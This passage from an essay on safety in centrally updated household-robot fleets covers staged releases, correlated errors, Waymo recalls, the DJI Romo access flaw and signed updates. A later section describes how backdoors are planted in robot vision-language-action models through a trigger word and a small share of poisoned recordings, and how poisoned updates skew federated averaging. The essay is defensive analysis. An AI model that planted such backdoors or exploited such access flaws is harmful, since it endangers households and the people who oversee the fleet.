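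CrowdStrike then introduced staged releases for these files as well. Each file now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a wait at each stage and a rollback if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where the files arrive. These changes are sensible, but they suit faults that crash machines immediately. A robot that grips glasses slightly too hard keeps running normally, and the provider finds out only if someone reports the breakages.

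### When a fix is urgent

Waiting can also injure people. Suppose robots running the current version force the cooker's lid, causing about ten scalds a day across a fleet of 100,000, and a new version stops this. If the provider followed the 24-day schedule above, about 235 more scalds would occur before the whole fleet had the fix.

Suppose the fix has a 5% chance of hiding a fault that injures someone once in 1,000 robot-days, and the provider needs one day to notice and withdraw it. Releasing the fix to every robot at once would then carry a 5% chance of 100 injuries, or five injuries on average. On these figures, the provider should clearly skip the long stages. It should still run the fix on 100 robots for an hour first, which would probably reveal a fault as frequent as CrowdStrike's. An hour's delay would result in about 0.4 scalds on average.

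Stopping the robots from doing the dangerous task is often better still. The provider can send a short rule that tells them to leave pressure cookers to people, then test the new weights at the normal pace while households go without the convenience for a few weeks. A rule is easier to test than new weights, but CrowdStrike's failure shows that even a small file needs a brief trial first.

An urgent release is justified when people are getting hurt, no simple rule can prevent the injuries, and the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected harm from a faulty fix. The provider also needs a working way to reverse the release. Updates that don't affect safety, such as a better way of folding towels, can wait.

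### Measurements that would show how fast is safe

The number of people an update injures before the provider stops it is roughly

robots with the update × injuries per robot-day × days until those robots stop using it.

If a faulty update causes one injury per 10,000 robot-days and the provider takes three days to react, sending it to 10,000 robots will injure three people on average. A provider that reacts within half a day could send the same update to 60,000 robots and expect the same number of injuries. The safe speed of a release therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider learns of an injury and how quickly the robots return to the old version. The provider can measure how quickly robots return by releasing a harmless test update, ordering a rollback, and counting how many have gone back after an hour, a day and a week.

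To tell whether an update has made things worse, the provider also needs the injury and breakage rates of the version already in use, counted the same way at every stage. It needs to measure negative flips in real handling as well as on pictures, with separate figures for dangerous objects. The success rates that *SOP* and Zhang and colleagues report don't provide these numbers.

The most useful evidence would be a record of past updates that shows when each fault was found. If nearly all faults were found within the first 1,000 robot-days, long trials would mostly delay good updates. If many were found only after the full release, the trials were too short, the trial homes were too similar, or the households weren't reporting what went wrong.

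## When the central model is wrong

A staged release can catch a faulty update, but it can't catch a fault that appears later because the world has changed. Suppose a shop starts selling a pressure cooker that looks like a stockpot. The shared model passed its trials months earlier, when no home had such a cooker, and now robots all over the country mistake it for a stockpot in the same week. This is a shared error, a mistake that many robots make because they run the same model. Robots that learn separately also make mistakes, but different ones in different homes. Much of the disagreement over which design is better is about whether one shared mistake is worse than many separate ones.

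### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose a fleet has *N* = 100,000 robots, and each has a *p* = 1% chance of misjudging a newly sold object. On average, *Np* = 1,000 robots will misjudge it, whether or not their errors are correlated. The correlation *r* between the robots' errors affects how much the actual number varies around 1,000. If *r* is 0, one robot's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, either all the robots err or none do.

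The variance, a measure of this spread, has two parts. Each robot contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each robot paired with each other robot contributes *r* times as much. There are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairings, so

variance = *N* *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) *r* *p*(1 − *p*) = *N* *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance from the average.

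| Correlation *r* | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,950 |

If the robots' errors are independent, between 900 and 1,100 of the 100,000 robots will be wrong about nearly every new object. If the errors are fully shared, all 100,000 will be wrong about one new object in 100, and none will be wrong about the other 99. Even a correlation of 0.001, too small to notice by comparing two robots, makes the standard deviation of the number of robots that are wrong ten times as large as it is with independent errors, because the correlation adds up over about ten billion ordered pairs of robots.

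For some harms, only the average number of errors matters. A broken plate costs its owner the same however many other plates break that day. If 1,000 new objects come out in a year, either design produces an average of about a million misjudgements. Even if the robots share every error, the total has a standard deviation of about 315,000, so a provider that pays for breakages can still budget for them.

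Other harms depend on how many errors happen on the worst day, because the people who deal with them can only handle so many at once. Suppose each misjudgement leads to a call to a poisons helpline that can answer 2,000 calls a day. If the errors are independent, the helpline answers every call. If all the robots err on the same day, it gets 100,000 calls and leaves 98,000 unanswered. Averaged over all new objects, that is 980 unanswered calls out of every 1,000. Hospitals, repair services and insurers have similar limits.

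### How long each mistake lasts

The formula counts each robot once, but a robot that misjudges an object will usually misjudge it again, so the total harm also depends on how soon someone corrects the mistake.

Suppose each robot handles the new object once a day, and the provider needs three days to find and fix a shared error. The central system then averages 1% × 100,000 × 3 = 3,000 misjudgements per new object. With separate learning, about 1,000 robots are wrong, and each stays wrong until its household notices. If the mistake is obvious, such as a cup on the wrong shelf, the owner corrects it at once and the total is about 1,000. If owners take a month to notice, the total is 30,000.

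Separate learning works better for mistakes that owners can see, but a shared system is better when they can't easily see the problem, such as a medicine stored where it gets too warm. Suppose only one affected household in 1,000 spots the problem on a given day. An error shared by every robot would produce about 100 matching reports on the first day. A thousand robots that had each made a different error would produce about one report in total, which the provider could easily dismiss.

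Pooled data should also make some mistakes less likely. If pooling halves *p* to 0.5%, the average falls to 500 errors, but with fully shared errors the standard deviation is still about 7,050. Very bad days become less frequent, but the number of errors on each one stays the same.

### How a wrong belief arises and survives

Wrong labels can cause the central model to misidentify an object. Suppose the provider receives 100 pictures of a new cooker, and a hurried worker labels 60 of them as a stockpot. A model that learns the majority label will classify every such cooker as a stockpot.

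The central model can also become wrong when a manufacturer changes a product. Suppose a pan's maker replaces its heatproof handle with a plastic one of the same shape and colour. The fleet has 50,000 recordings of the old pan coming out of the oven undamaged and 100 of the new handle melting. A model that can't tell the two pans apart and gives every recording equal weight will estimate the chance of melting at about 0.2%. The more old recordings there are, the more new ones it takes to correct the estimate. The provider can reduce this problem by giving recent recordings more weight and by having the robot read the product code, if there is one.

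Data from some kinds of home can also outweigh data from the rest. Suppose 98% of the recordings show electric kettles and 2% stovetop kettles. A model that treats every kettle as electric is right 98% of the time, but it's wrong every day in the same few homes. The people in those homes may contribute the least data, because they own older robots or refuse to send recordings.

Errors are hardest to remove when the robots' own recordings reinforce them. Suppose the model that mistakes the cooker for a stockpot also labels new recordings. If the robots record the cooker 10,000 times and the model labels every recording "stockpot", the next training set has 10,060 wrong labels out of 10,100. Even after an engineer corrects the original 60, 99% of the labels are wrong. The provider therefore needs to record whether a person or a model supplied each label, and to discard the labels that came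 from a model with a known error.

An overly cautious belief can also persist because no robot tests it. If the shared model wrongly predicts that a new plastic bowl will melt in the dishwasher, every robot washes the bowl by hand, and the fleet never gets evidence that the bowl is dishwasher-safe. Robots that learn separately are less likely to all make this mistake. If only 1% of them hold the belief, the other 99% put the bowl in the dishwasher and find it undamaged, but the mistaken 1% can't learn from those results unless the robots share them. A provider could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having a few robots deliberately test the shared belief, where the owner has agreed and a mistake would ruin nothing more valuable than a bowl.

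### Waymo's recalls

Self-driving taxis provide the fullest public record of errors shared across robots. Waymo runs its taxi fleet on centrally updated software. When it finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo usually fixes the defect by updating the software remotely, without bringing the cars back to a garage.

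One early recall concerned object recognition. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that between 2022 and 2024 Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes but no injuries. Waymo had installed corrected software on every affected vehicle by late December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) reports that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

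**School buses.** The next fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

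Most cars had this release by mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. The fix reached every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Finding the fault and deciding on a fix took more than five weeks, about three times as long as distributing it.

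Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars away while children got on and off buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

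In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

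A car can pass a school bus for more than one reason, so the later incidents don't prove that the repair failed at what it was designed to do. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes one such case from 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The drivers of five other cars also passed the stopped bus, but these were separate mistakes that no software update could correct.

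**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected that the water might be too deep, but slowed the car instead of stopping it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software versions dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before this incident.

Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. The restriction was temporary, and the regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The restriction may also have been too narrow, because in May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California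 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

**Closed freeway lanes.** Also in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing a repair on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

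Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall 26E086 lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the November freeway incidents it cited happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective action Waymo took following May. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) reports that the department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had no repair ready when it filed the recall.

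Waymo filed a second recall the same day over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then disappeared from its view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, about two weeks before the filing.

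### What the recalls mean for robots in homes

| Fault | Vehicles recalled | First change to the whole fleet | Time to reach every vehicle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 1,212 | Software repair | About seven weeks | NBC Washington, NHTSA |
| School buses | 3,067 | Software repair | 12 days | NHTSA |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Restriction | Same day | NHTSA |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restriction on freeway driving | Not stated (13 days for the later software repair) | NHTSA |
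| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | End of freeway driving | Not stated | Rivers |

The recalls support both sides of the argument. Every recalled vehicle had the fault, but most never met the conditions that triggered it. The incidents were clustered: the 13 construction-zone entries in Waymo's June filing happened on three days, as one car after another met the same cones or signs. But Waymo could change every vehicle within days or weeks, and no authority could correct all the human drivers who pass school buses that quickly.

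Being able to change every car quickly didn't guarantee that the first change would be enough. A repair removes a cause that engineers have identified, but cars may drive into closed lanes for several reasons. A provider that fixes how its robots open one lid lock should therefore look for other locks that could cause the same accident. After the fix, it should count every accident with the same result, whatever the cause.

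A system can have such faults and still have a good average record. CBS News quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a construction crew is still at risk when three cars drive into its closed lane. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars will have to encounter unusual situations and learn to handle them one at a time, through repeated recalls. Household robots would probably have to learn about unusual objects the same way, and there are many more unusual objects than unusual road situations.

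A provider of household robots would have less control than Waymo, which owns every recalled vehicle. Waymo knows which software each car runs, doesn't need to notify any owners, and can stop its cars from using a whole class of roads. Household robots belong to people who may refuse an update, leave the robot switched off for a month, or object when it stops cooking. The provider may not even know which homes have the dangerous cooker.

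Mistakes in homes are also harder for outsiders to notice. Cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars, police issued citations and a school district counted them. If a robot stores medicine in the wrong place, only the people who live there may see it. However, a household robot can avoid a single object, such as a pressure cooker, and continue with its other chores, whereas a taxi company can't operate without putting its cars in traffic.

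### Research on algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms choosing among the same job applicants can make worse choices overall when they all switch to one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before. This result depends on the firms competing for the same applicants. Robots in separate homes don't compete for the same objects, so the proof gives little reason to reject a more accurate shared model for them.

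*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied a closer parallel, in which several systems all fail the same person. It compared how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems erred independently, and found that systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Similarly, buying a second robot that learned from the same data would not help the family with the stove kettle.

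A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), evaluated more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

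These were language models answering questions, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for household robots. But vision-language-action models are often built from such models, so the result suggests that two competing robot makers could end up with much the same blind spots.

This weakens an obvious remedy, running two different shared models, each on half of the fleet. If the models erred independently, the chance that a new object misleads every robot would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The chance that it misleads at least half of them would rise from 1% to about 2%, and the average number of robots misled would stay at 1,000. The provider would pay to train and test two models, and would get much less protection than calculated here if their errors were strongly correlated.

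### Local learning on a common base

Robots that learn locally still share errors if they all start from the same base model. Local learning corrects a robot's beliefs about things in its own home, but the robot has no local experience of an object that has just gone on sale, so it relies on what the base model learned. Errors are therefore likely to be most correlated across robots for new objects, where the worst-day problem is most serious.

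Models trained separately on the same data don't make independent errors either. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network twice, the second version was wrong on 30.3% of the test pictures. Both versions were wrong on about 24%, and only the second was wrong on the other 6.4%. If the first had the same error rate as the second, independent errors would have overlapped on only about 9% of the pictures, and the actual overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

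That figure describes different networks given the same picture, whereas a fleet has identical networks viewing the same product in different kitchens. Differences in lighting and angle would make some robots recognise the cooker and others miss it, so *r* would be below 1 even with one shared model. The values of *r* for the two designs may be closer than the terms "shared" and "local" suggest.

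Local learning would also have to greatly reduce the correlation to make the worst day much better. In the fleet of 100,000, halving *r* from 0.7 to 0.35 reduces the standard deviation only from about 8,300 to 5,900. The stronger argument for local learning is that an owner can correct the robot after its first mistake, without waiting for the provider.

### Force and speed limits outside the learned model

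Whichever design a robot uses, it needs protection that still works when the model is wrong. The simplest is a small separate program that checks every movement the model commands and caps its force and speed. This program doesn't rely on identifying the object, so it still works if the model mistakes a cooker for a stockpot.

Speed limits work because the kinetic energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. If an arm and its load have a combined moving mass of 4 kilograms, their kinetic energy at one metre per second is ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 joules. At a quarter of that speed it is 0.125 joules, a sixteenth as much, and the robot has more time to stop.

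Force is harder to limit, since a cap low enough to protect a wine glass is too low to open a jar. If the learned model decides which cap applies, a model error can select the wrong one. It is safer to set a low cap by default and let the robot exceed it only when a person confirms the task or a separate sensor shows that more force is safe. The provider also shouldn't change the caps in the same release as the weights, because one bad release could then break both the model and the caps that limit its errors.

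These limits do nothing about mistakes that need hardly any force. A robot can pour drain cleaner into a glass slowly and gently.

### A second, independent detector

For such dangers the robot needs a second way to recognise the hazard. Suppose the main model and a second detector each miss a dangerous object 1% of the time. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is now the correlation between the two detectors' errors. Out of 100,000 encounters, both would miss about 10 if their errors are independent, 109 at a correlation of 0.1, and 703 at 0.7. In the last case, the second detector catches only about 30% of what the first one misses.

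A second camera model trained on similar pictures is therefore a poor check on the central model. A detector that uses different information is much better. For example, a scanner can read the product code on the drain cleaner, a thermometer can show whether a pan is hot, and a scale can show that a supposed stockpot is too heavy to be one. If the owner has poured the drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle, the scanner fails too, and the robot might need a chemical sensor to detect the drain cleaner.

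The detector also has to be able to stop the movement. Waymo's software had detected the floodwater, but the car drove on at a lower speed. In a household robot, the second detector's signal should go straight to the program that limits the motors, so the learned model can't weigh it against finishing the task.

### Stopping when unsure

A robot should stop and ask when the expected harm of continuing outweighs the annoyance of being asked. Suppose an interruption is as bad for the household as losing 20 cents, and serving someone drain cleaner would do at least $50,000 worth of harm. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of that mistake is above 0.20 ÷ 50,000, or one in 250,000. If it can't tell a sock from a glove, it should put the item in a drawer without asking, because a mistake would do little harm.

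This rule works only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is roughly right, and the model may be highly confident in a shared error. The model that misclassifies every new cooker as a stockpot may assign that label 99.9% confidence each time. The robot should also stop when its detectors disagree or when an object responds unexpectedly, such as when a lid that should lift freely doesn't move.

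Asking a person doesn't guarantee the right answer, as the remote assistant's mistake in Austin showed. For dangerous objects, the robot could require that the person's answer agree with a sensor. If a stop arm is visibly out, or a pressure pin is up, the robot shouldn't continue just because someone looking at a screen answered "no".

Stopping can also cause problems across the whole fleet at once. If a new product confuses every robot, 100,000 of them may ask for help on the same day, and a remote support team sized for average demand will be overwhelmed. Waymo's cars got stuck in a similar way during a power cut in San Francisco. Household robots should direct most of their questions to the people at home, because there are as many of them as there are robots. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't simply freeze. It needs a fixed routine for setting the pan down on a surface it has already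 checked, and it should be able to run that routine without the model that caused the doubt.

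## When the central system is compromised

An attacker who controls the central system can cause the same error across a whole fleet, and can choose what the error is and when it happens. This makes the system a far more valuable target than a single robot. It is also easier to defend, because a provider can pay security staff to watch it day and night and a household can't. The two sides disagree about whether one well-guarded target is safer than many weakly guarded ones.

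As with shared errors, both designs can expose the same number of homes on average. A 1% yearly chance of a break-in exposes an average of 1,000 homes a year, whether that chance applies to one central system serving 100,000 robots or to each robot separately. The central system exposes fewer homes on average only if it is better defended than a typical home, and even then a successful attack exposes all 100,000 at once.

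Attackers also put more effort into a target that is worth more. A break-in that costs $1 million makes no sense for one kitchen, but for 100,000 kitchens it costs $10 each. But robots in separate homes aren't fully separate targets, because a flaw in one robot model's software is in every home with that model.

An attacker can compromise a fleet in three ways. They can send false data from robots, so that the provider unknowingly trains a bad model. They can take over the servers or the release process and send out false updates. Or they can misuse the remote-access channel that owners use to watch and steer their robots from outside the home. The best-documented case in homes involves remote access.

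### The DJI Romo flaw of February 2026

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to The Verge's report, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his own token, the digital key that proves to the servers who is connecting. When his program connected with that token, about 7,000 vacuums responded.

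Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter on 10 February. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Each robot sent a message every three seconds with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had encountered. The total was over 10,000 devices when it included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

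The reporter then supplied the serial number of a vacuum that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. DroneXL (2026) had noted at the Romo's European launch that the robot stored its room maps on board instead of in the cloud. The robot still transmitted this floor plan, so storing maps on board did not keep it private.

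Accounts differ on how much access Azdoufal had to the vacuums' cameras. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials opened live camera feeds and microphones on nearly 7,000 vacuums, and TechSpot adds that he could steer them. In a demonstration for The Verge's reporter, Azdoufal opened only his own robot's video feed, without its PIN. He said he had tested remote viewing and control with a friend. DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras, microphones and movement controls before the demonstration. It acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video.

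The case is therefore strong evidence that one owner's credential gave access to the maps and status of thousands of homes, and reasonable evidence that it also gave access to cameras, microphones and movement controls. Nobody reported that Azdoufal or anyone else had sent the vacuums a false update or changed their knowledge of objects.

An intruder who controls a robot's movements can do harm without giving it false knowledge. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums, chased pets with them and made them shout racist slurs. An intruder could use a robot with arms to turn on a hob or open the front door.

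### Why encryption did not help, and how DJI repaired the flaw

DJI said that the connection between the Romo and its servers had always used TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS stops outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, but here the server itself sent the messages to the wrong person.

The vacuums used MQTT, in which devices send messages to a central program called a broker. Each message belongs to a topic, and the broker forwards it to whoever subscribes to that topic. Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that each device should have access only to its own topic. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which robots were his, so he could subscribe to every robot's topic.

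DJI says it found the flaw in an internal review in late January. It repaired some of its servers on 8 February and the rest on 10 February. About half an hour before Azdoufal's demonstration, the company had told The Verge that the problem was resolved. By the next morning, his program could no longer reach any robots, including his own. Owners had nothing to install because the fault was on the servers. This is an advantage of a central system, although the central system also created the exposure.

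The repair did not fix everything Azdoufal found. Owners could still view their own robot's video without the PIN, and The Verge withheld details of another flaw because it was so serious. DroneXL reported that at least one flaw was still unfixed on 17 February. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*, Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries.

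DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI was a little more cautious in its statement to The Verge, where it attributed nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds. If the Romo held them in January, the certifiers either did not test whether the servers checked who owned each robot, or tested this and missed the fault.

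A provider can reduce this risk by having each robot check permissions itself. The robot would accept live commands only if they were signed with a key stored on its owner's phone, and the provider's servers would relay encrypted messages that they could not read or forge. This would also protect owners from the provider's staff. Security researcher Kevin Finisterre pointed out to The Verge that storing data on a US server does not stop DJI employees elsewhere from reading it. DJI now advertises end-to-end encryption for the Romo and a Local Data Mode, added later, that uploads no video or map data.

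### False data from robots

An attacker who can't get into the servers can still buy a robot and send false recordings from it. This is called poisoning. Its most worrying form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the robot encounters a trigger such as a particular word or object.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a backdoor on a real robot arm that picked up a Lego brick and placed it on a black square. They trained a small vision-language-action model on 320 genuine recordings and three false ones, just under 1% of the total. In the false recordings, the instruction contained an invented word and the arm went to one fixed position. After training, the arm failed in all 90 attempts with the word in the instruction. Without the word it succeeded about half the time, the same as a model trained only on genuine recordings, so an ordinary test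 would not have revealed the backdoor.

Even one false recording lowered the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. Part of that fall came from the word being unfamiliar, which alone lowered the clean model's success rate to 27.8%. The study covers one task, one model and one kind of sabotage.

Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it freeze. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, altered 1% of the demonstrations so that the robot would do the attacker's task instead of its owner's when it saw a certain object. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of attempts with the object present. It still completed its normal tasks in 95.2% of attempts without the object, compared with a published 97.6% for the unaltered model. The researchers also report hijacking real robots.

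Their attacker controls the training process as well as some of the data, so the result mainly shows what someone could do after taking over the provider's training servers. Older methods, which mix false demonstrations into ordinary training, are closer to what a robot's owner could attempt. At the same 1%, the better of the two older methods Huang and colleagues tested completed the attacker's task in only about 15% of attempts, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. False recordings alone may therefore be enough to disable a robot but much less reliable for making it carry out an attacker's task.

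| Study | False data | Attacker controls training? | Attacker's goal | Result with the trigger | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 3 recordings added to 320 | No | Robot stops doing its task | 0% success at the task | Real arm |
| Huang and colleagues, older method | 1% of demonstrations | No | Robot does another task | About 15% success for the attacker | Simulation |
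| Huang and colleagues, new method | 1% of demonstrations | Yes | Robot does another task | 78.2% success for the attacker on average | Simulation, with some trials on real robots |

A large fleet protects against poisoning only if an attack's success depends more on the share of false data than on the number of false recordings. If an attacker needs to supply 1% of the data and 100,000 robots contribute equally, the attacker must control 1,000 robots. But Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about 250 false samples were enough to poison models of very different sizes. Nobody has shown whether the same holds for robots, but if it did, one robot uploading 20 false recordings a day could supply 250 in 13 days.

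A provider can prepare for either possibility by limiting how many recordings from any one robot enter the training data. With a limit of ten, an attacker who needed 250 recordings would have to control 25 robots. The provider should also store the source of every recording, so that engineers can remove the recordings from any robot an attacker controlled and retrain from weights saved before those recordings were used.

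A staged release is a weak defence against backdoors, because robots in the trial homes behave normally until someone uses the trigger. The attacker can wait until the whole fleet has the update before using it.

### Averaging when some robots lie

In federated learning the provider never receives the recordings, so it can't look for false ones. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of poisoning: an attacker can falsify the data a robot trains on, or directly falsify the changes to the weights.

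Suppose ten robots each send a new value for one weight. Nine send 0.4, and an attacker's robot sends 10. The mean is

(9 × 0.4 + 10) ÷ 10 = 13.6 ÷ 10 = 1.36,

more than three times the honest value. The attacker can get any result they like, for example 5 by sending 46.4. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly warns that a single malicious participant can skew plain averaging.

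The median is the middle value when the server sorts the values, or the mean of the middle two if there is an even number of them. Here both middle values are 0.4, so the median is 0.4, and it stays 0.4 even if the attacker sends a value of one million. According to *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024), this protection lasts as long as most of the values come from honest participants. A milder rule is to cap extreme values before averaging, as the table does with a cap of 1.

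| Values sent | Mean | Median | Mean after capping each value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robots send 0.4, one sends 10 | 1.36 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Four robots send 0.4, six send 10 | 6.16 | 10 | 0.76 |

The median gives less protection when homes are weighted by their number of examples, as they usually are in federated averaging. If nine homes have 100 examples each and the attacker claims to have 1,000, the attacker holds 53% of the total, so the weighted median is the attacker's value, 10. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found the same weakness in medical data. One of six skin clinics held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median copied that clinic's changes. When Malkani simulated an attack by that clinic, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. A server should not let a robot gain influence by claiming more examples.

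The median also discards correct values that differ from the rest. Suppose the value 10 comes from an honest household whose kettle has an unusually stiff lid. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so it discards the household's value, even though fleets are meant to pool knowledge about rare objects like this one.

Malkani measured this drawback with no attacker present. On the skin images, the largest clinic's changes were the most unusual, so the median reduced its influence to about half of an equal share, and overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. On heart-disease data, the median cut the smallest hospital's influence by about half, but overall accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8%. A method that limits the size of each clinic's change, like the cap in the table, kept accuracy on the skin images at 49.4%. The tests used simple models and four to six medical centres, so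 the figures don't carry over to robots, but they suggest trying a cap before a median.

An attacker can also avoid extreme values. In Malkani's simulation on heart-disease data, the attacker sent changes within the normal spread of honest ones. The accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital barely changed under plain averaging but fell by 9.5 percentage points under the median.

Robust rules work least well when honest participants disagree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that these rules recover the true average exactly if the honest values are equal and in the majority, but that the possible error grows as the honest values spread out. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that real participants differ in their surroundings and preferences,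 as households do. *FedStrategist* (2025) tested a rule called Krum, which selects the change most similar to its neighbours. With five malicious participants out of 20, Krum failed completely when the participants' data differed strongly.

A provider should therefore use robust averaging for general object knowledge, such as how one make of kettle opens, and keep personal object knowledge in the home. It also has to choose between robust averaging and basic secure aggregation, because basic secure aggregation hides the individual values the server needs to calculate a median.

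### How a robot checks an update

Careful training doesn't help if an attacker can take over the servers and send out a different file. Attackers often get in with stolen logins. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a technique. Thales sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

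The Update Framework is a general design for distributing software safely. *Baseline functionality for security and control of commodity IoT devices* (2018) describes the framework's aim as resilience when attackers have obtained signing keys. On a household robot, the main checks work as follows.

1. **Signature.** The provider's program computes a short fingerprint of the new weights and signs it with a private key. The robot has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It computes the fingerprint of the file it received and compares the two. If anyone has changed even one of five billion weights, the fingerprints differ.
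2. **Version number.** An old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker could resend last year's weights to bring back a known flaw. This is a replay attack. The signed information therefore includes a version number, and the robot refuses any number lower than its own. If the provider wants a rollback, it signs the old weights again under a new, higher number.
3. **Several keys.** Different people hold the keys, and the robot accepts an update only if enough of them have signed. Suppose it requires three signatures out of five, and each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is about one in 100,000. If all five keys are on the same server, it is back to about 1%.
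4. **Refusal.** If any check fails, the robot deletes the file, keeps its current version and reports the failure. It offers no "install anyway" button, because an attacker could persuade an owner to press it.

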